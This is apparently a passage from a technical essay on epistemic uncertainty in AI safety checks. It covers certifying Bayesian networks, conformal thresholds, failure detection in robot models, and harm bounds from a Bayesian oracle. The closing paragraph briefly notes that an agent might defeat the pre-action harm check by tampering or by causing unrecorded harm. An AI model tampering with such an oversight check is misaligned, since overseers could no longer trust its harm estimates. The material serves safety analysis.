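1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put a box around it, giving each weight a range.
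2. Calculate the range of outputs that any network in the box could produce for any input in the region.
3. Keep the box if all these outputs are safe.
4. Repeat, merge overlapping boxes and add up their posterior probability.

Step 2 uses interval arithmetic. When a weight and an activation each have a range, their smallest and largest products come from the ends of the two ranges. The algorithm adds up these extremes and passes them through each layer. Bounding each layer with straight lines instead gives tighter limits but took about five times as long in the experiments.

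Suppose the small network $f(x) = b + v \cdot \max(0, x)$ takes inputs from 1 to 2, and its outputs must be at most 5. Its posterior is Gaussian, with independent parameters $v = 1.5 \pm 0.25$ and $b = 0.25 \pm 0.125$ (mean ± standard deviation). A box extending two standard deviations on either side of each mean has $v$ between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 0.5. The largest possible output in this box is $0.5 + 2 \times 2 = 4.5$, so every network in it is safe. The box contains $0.954^2$, or 91%, of the posterior, which proves that $P_{\text{safe}}$, the posterior probability that the network is safe, is at least 91%. The true value is about 99.97%.

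*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* narrows this kind of gap by enlarging each safe box until the check fails. In the example, the box can grow to 2.8 standard deviations, which raises the bound to 99%. A second version uses the network's gradient to stretch the box further in directions that don't bring the output closer to the limit. On digit images and CIFAR-10 photographs, the resulting bounds were up to 40% tighter than those from fixed-size boxes.

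The 2020 paper tested its method on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, using a network with 512 hidden units. One rule required "descend" to be the highest-scoring advice throughout a set of situations. The lower bounds for four such rules were between 0.97 and 0.9999, and each took between half a minute and 12 minutes to calculate. For handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers, the lower bound was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images. But these bounds covered changes of only up to 0.001 in each pixel, which is about a quarter of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

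Wicker and colleagues later added upper bounds by collecting boxes in which every network breaks the rule. They also bounded the averaged prediction. They divided the whole input space of another collision-avoidance task, with four inputs, into 1.8 million regions. They certified about 74% of the regions as safe ($P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98) and 21% as unsafe ($P_{\text{safe}}$ below 0.05). The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so many of its correct answers were not robust to small changes in the input. The strong left and right turns, which had less training data, did worst, with only about 55% of regions certified safe.

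These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's settings of five boxes, each reaching 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the sampled weights. For one Gaussian weight, that range contains at most 98.8% of the probability. For 1,000 independent weights, a box contains at most $0.988^{1000}$, or about 0.0004%. This network has more than 1,000 weights, so five such boxes cannot add up to 98%. Either the boxes were wider than described or the calculation combined them in some other way, so nobody should rely on these certificates without recalculating them. The paper's traffic-sign results raise the same question, because they used three boxes for a network with 471,000 weights.

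In the traffic-sign task, an ordinarily trained BNN told two kinds of sign apart with 98% accuracy, but Wicker and colleagues couldn't certify any of its predictions. Training for robustness let them certify 54% of the tested images as correctly classified, but reduced accuracy to 72%. They also report certifying uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise, meaning that neither class could exceed a probability of 55% even after small changes to the image. The same held for eight of ten nonsense signs.

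Large networks are difficult to certify because a box of weights has to be wide in every direction. To contain 90% of an independent Gaussian posterior, it must extend 3.9 standard deviations either side of the mean for 1,000 weights and 5.3 for a million. The interval calculation also assumes that all the weights take their worst values at once, so the output range soon becomes too wide to certify anything.

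*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates robustness by sampling networks and applying existing verification methods to each one. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 independent samples are enough to estimate the share of safe networks to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of weights. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate, which holds with certainty for the given distribution of weights.

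Both approaches describe the distribution they are given, which usually only approximates the exact posterior. Suppose that at some input the mean output is 3, the limit is 5 and the approximate posterior has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 99.997% of its functions are safe at that input. If the exact posterior's standard deviation is ten times as large, as Foong and colleagues often found in gaps between data, only 66% of its functions are safe. A perfect approximation would not help the dosing system, because all its samples give a risk near 1%, so a certificate that the estimated risk stays below 5% would be correct but useless.

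### Looking for inputs where the model is wrongly certain

Benchmark out-of-distribution datasets can reveal some failures but can't rule out others. A digit classifier that makes low-confidence predictions on images of clothing may still make high-confidence predictions on some other kind of image, and nobody can list every kind.

D'Angelo and Henning propose testing in the opposite direction, by generating inputs for which the model's epistemic uncertainty is low and comparing them with the training data. One way to generate them is to draw candidate inputs at random and keep each with a probability that falls as its uncertainty rises. If the uncertainty follows the training distribution, the remaining inputs should resemble the training data, which the tester can check with a statistical measure of the difference between two samples.

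This test would have caught the fault in the dosing system even if the tester hadn't thought of kidneys, because many of the generated patients would have kidney failure and the training set contains no such patients. The test would be less useful for the infrared networks, which made errors on tissue that they processed as similar to the training images.

A model can fail the test and still make correct predictions. For example, a model with a periodic prior is confident far outside the data, so it fails even if the pattern really does continue there. Random images would almost never look like a photograph or a digit, so testing an image model requires a more efficient search. The digit model with the ReLU kernel would have failed, since the inputs it was most certain about hardly looked like digits.

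### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Even a score that ranks inputs well needs a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from a calibration set of examples that played no part in training. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$, it sorts the $N$ calibration scores and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. With 50 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 49th. If a new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the 51 is equally probable, its score has a chance of at most 2/51, or 3.9%, of being above the threshold.

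The guarantee needs no assumption about the prior or posterior and holds even for a useless score. It limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the system detects any failures. It also holds only on average over cases, so one group of patients could have far more false alarms than another.

Exchangeability fails when the inputs shift. If the dosing system's calibration set contains only patients with healthy kidneys, the guarantee doesn't cover patients with kidney failure. Collecting calibration examples from these patients would restore the guarantee, but the hospital could then use some of those examples for training.

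### Detecting failures in robots

Robots provide a practical test because a failed task is easy to observe. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They made four altered copies of a trained model by adding random changes to some of its weight matrices:

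$$\Delta W = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\, A B^\top.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer and $\sigma$ sets the strength. The uncertainty score is the variance between the movements that the original and the four copies output, averaged over recent steps. The robot always carries out the original's movement.

The simulated tests covered 6,000 attempts at household tasks with changed object positions, surroundings or object appearance. Conformal prediction set each threshold from 50 successful attempts under familiar conditions, with $\alpha = 0.05$. In the real-world test, a robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box had to handle a black cup instead, and it failed in 20 of 50 attempts. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without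 an alarm.

| Score | AUROC, simulation | Balanced accuracy, simulation | AUROC, real robot | Balanced accuracy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement after weight changes | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Entropy of sampled movements | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Novelty of internal features (trained detector) | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.908 |
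| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 0.733 |

Changing the weights worked best on average in simulation, and it beat the variance of sampled movements from a single model in all 12 groups of tasks. But its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across groups. Its balanced accuracy of 0.76 would mean it caught only 57% of failures if false alarms had stayed at 5%. The alarm came, on average, a little over halfway through the attempt, which may be too late to prevent damage. On the real robot, the detector trained on familiar features did better than changing the weights.

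The altered copies are not posterior samples, because Lee and Har did not weight them by how well they fit the training data. The method needs no retraining, but Lee and Har chose $\sigma$ using recorded successes and failures. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where even 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Anyone using the method on a new robot therefore needs some recorded failures to tune $\sigma$.

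*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) measures unfamiliarity directly, as the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. The Gaussian process uses the internal features of one trained robot model, with the training demonstrations as its data. This score worked about as well as disagreement between two separately trained models for ranking tasks by failure rate and choosing new demonstrations, and it was up to about 50 times faster to compute.

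They also tested handing over the situations with the highest uncertainty to a stronger model, which stood in for a human supervisor. The uncertainty score earned credit only if the stronger model did better than the original one. This avoids a flaw in the usual test of abstention, which measures accuracy on the cases the system keeps. A system can improve that accuracy by rejecting cases whose outcomes are random. If both models succeed half the time because an object slips unpredictably, handing over gains nothing. If the original model succeeds 20% of the time and the supervisor 80%, handing over gains 60 percentage points.

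Keller and colleagues found that the established benchmark mostly tests whether a score separates well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. A robot deciding whether to stop during a familiar task needs a score that ranks situations within that task, but random variation between attempts makes this ranking hard to judge. When they deliberately altered camera images, instructions or the robot's reported state, one of their scores was better than the two-model ensemble at choosing which situations to hand over to the supervisor. The supervisor had been trained on the same kinds of alteration, which made it easier for a handover to help.

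### Does epistemic uncertainty always shrink with more data?

Robot developers collect demonstrations where epistemic uncertainty is high because they expect the new data to reduce it. Researchers disagree about whether new data reduces it by definition. Under a widely cited definition, which Young quotes, epistemic uncertainty "can be explained away given enough data". The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information.

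Young proves that the definition and the measure can't both be right. In the earlier example, a hidden bit sets the label at input 1, but all the training inputs are 0. The measure counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, although no amount of training data reduces it. By the definition it would be aleatoric, yet a person who knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that only data from another source can remove.

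The second part, epistemic uncertainty, can nearly disappear after a few observations of the right kind. Suppose the label at input 1 is wrong 10% of the time. The epistemic uncertainty there starts at 0.53 bits, and ten observations at input 1 reduce it to less than 0.01 bits on average.

Defenders of the usual definition can reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, from any source. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but points out that people who apply the definition in practice assume more data of the same kind. Recent wording is often more careful, as when Keller and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more *relevant* demonstrations. The disagreement is then largely about words, but the hospital could still waste money by recording more patients with healthy kidneys.

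Data can even create epistemic uncertainty, measured as the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the output. Suppose these are two independent coin flips and a sensor reports only whether they match. The mutual information is zero before the report and one bit after it, because each coin then determines the other. This is consistent with the proof by Fellaji and colleagues that new data reduce mutual information on average, because their proof assumes that the new observation and the output are independent once the unknown quantity is known, and here they are not.

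Young also shows that the networks in an ensemble can stop disagreeing while the uncertainty remains. Suppose training on many similar tasks has taught every network to give the correct prediction for input 1, which is 50%. The networks then agree, although the hidden bit is still unknown. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell by a factor of about a thousand while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same. If the label stood for harm, a rule that stops the system when the networks disagree would let it act, while the rule based on the average probability would stop it because 50% is far above 5%.

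### Averages and ranges

Averaging the networks' predictions can hide a rare high estimate of harm. If 99 networks estimate a 1% probability of harm and one estimates 40%, the average is 1.4% and the system acts. A credal set, which is a set of plausible probability distributions, keeps the whole range from 1% to 40%. A cautious rule could stop the system whenever the top of the range is above 5%. But the range doesn't show how many networks gave each estimate, so one badly trained network can stop the system.

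Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two representations using the same predictions. They represented the outputs of a BNN or an ensemble either as a distribution, giving each output equal weight, or as a set, keeping only the lowest and highest probability for each class. They tried three uncertainty measures with each representation, on 14 benchmarks with six kinds of model and ten runs per configuration.

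Neither representation was always better, and the result depended on the measure. The differences were clearer in out-of-distribution detection than in selective prediction, where the system abstains on its most uncertain cases. Wang and colleagues therefore give no general reason to prefer sets, but they didn't test cases where some errors are worse than others, which is the main reason for caution in a safety decision. In the dosing system, the range would be 0.8% to 1.2%, so it would fail in the same way as the average.

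### Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) aim for a check that runs before each action of an AI system and blocks the action if an upper bound on the probability of harm is too high. They start with a set of theories of the world, one of which is assumed to be correct. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the highest probability of harm that any of them gives is a safe upper bound. If some fit better, Bayes' rule can determine which are still plausible, and the bound can ignore the rest, however pessimistic they are.

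The table has three theories about one proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 1% | 0.0093 |
| B | 0.06 | 3% | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 30% | 0.0030 |

The average probability of harm is 1.4%, so the ordinary rule permits the action. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. They prove that, after enough observations, the harm probability under this theory is at least as high as under the true one. Here they would choose A, which gives a bound of 1%. If C is true, this bound is far too low, because there have not yet been enough observations. The theorem doesn't specify how many are enough.

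Its proof relies on the true theory eventually dominating the others. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the true theory's advantage over a rival by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions. If the divergence is 0.01, reaching an advantage of 1,000 to 1 takes about 690 observations. If two theories predict the same training data, the divergence is zero and the advantage never grows. The theorem excludes such pairs, so it doesn't apply to Young's hidden bit or to a hospital that sees only healthy kidneys.

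Bengio and colleagues also prove bounds on the probability of harm for data that are not independent, which hold with a chosen probability. One simple bound uses the fact that the true theory's posterior has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior. We can therefore discard every theory whose posterior is below $\delta$ times its own prior and take the highest harm probability among the rest as an upper bound, which holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

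Suppose the true theory had a prior of at least 0.1. With $\delta = 0.05$, the cut-off is 0.005, all three theories remain and the bound is 30%, so the system stops. With $\delta = 0.2$, the cut-off is 0.02, theory C drops out and the bound is 3%, so the system acts, but this bound may fail up to 20% of the time. The method also handles two theories that fit the training data equally well, because it keeps both and uses the more pessimistic one.

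All these bounds require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. The dosing system's prior excludes any effect of kidney function, so it doesn't meet this requirement. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is excluded, the posterior for independent data concentrates on the theories closest to it. Those theories can still be wrong about patients unlike the ones in the data, even if they predict well for familiar patients.

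A further problem is that the proofs cover a list of separate theories, whereas a BNN has a continuum of possible weights, each with probability zero. If the small network $b + v \cdot \max(0, x)$ has only negative training inputs, some value of $v$ predicts harm at any positive input, so a system that considered every possible network and acted on the most pessimistic one would always stop there. A cut-off based on posterior density would exclude extreme values of $v$, but where there are no data, the prior alone determines which values are extreme.

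The method also needs data that contain information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such data to future work. They describe how an agent might defeat the check by tampering. If an action can lead to harm that goes unrecorded, the estimated probability of harm will be too low, even if the system calculates it carefully.
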